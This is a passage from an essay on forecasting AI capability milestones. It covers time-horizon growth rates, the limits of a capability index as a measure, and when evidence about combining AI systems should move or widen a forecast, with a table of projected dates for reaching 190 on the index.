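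A forum post also called *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027. The 3.6-month doubling time that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is also about tenfold a year, so growth had not yet slowed.

Even with a stable slope, five points near 130 on the index may represent a different amount of progress in ability than five points near 174. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of each interval depends on the assumptions of the statistical model. The months still measure how long single models took to gain five points, but not how much more useful the combination is.

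### When to move the date and when to widen the range

A forecaster should move the forecast date only after someone has built the combination and tested it on new questions against a single system with the same tools and budget. The combination's lead over that system should also be longer than the uncertainty in the trend. Few of the combinations of language models tested so far meet these conditions. Combinations of theorem provers that use different methods meet most of them, because a proof checker removes the problem of choosing between answers.

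Widening the range makes more sense when the possible gain is large but nobody has shown how to achieve it. This applies if union coverage is far above the best single score and every router has failed, or if two systems have opposite strengths at different steps and nobody has connected them. The range should extend towards earlier dates, because a forecaster can always fall back on the best single system. It should extend further where a program can check answers, since someone could then build a successful combination quickly.

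Suppose we want to forecast when AI will reach 190 on the index, 16 points above the November 2026 record. The dates below assume that a combination of systems has a 5-point lead, and they cover two possible trends.

| | 14 points a year | 28 points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Best single system | end of 2027 | June 2027 |
| Combination 5 points ahead | August 2027 | March 2027 |

Combining systems brings the date forward by about four months on the slower trend and two on the faster one. Doubling the slope brings it forward by almost seven months for the single system. If the 5-point lead is only a possibility, a forecaster who trusts the slower trend could keep the end of 2027 as the central date and extend the range back to August. One who is unsure of the slope should extend it back to March. In 2025, Todd often forecast the midpoint between a slow trend and a fast one, and a range that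 covered both would have come closer to what happened.
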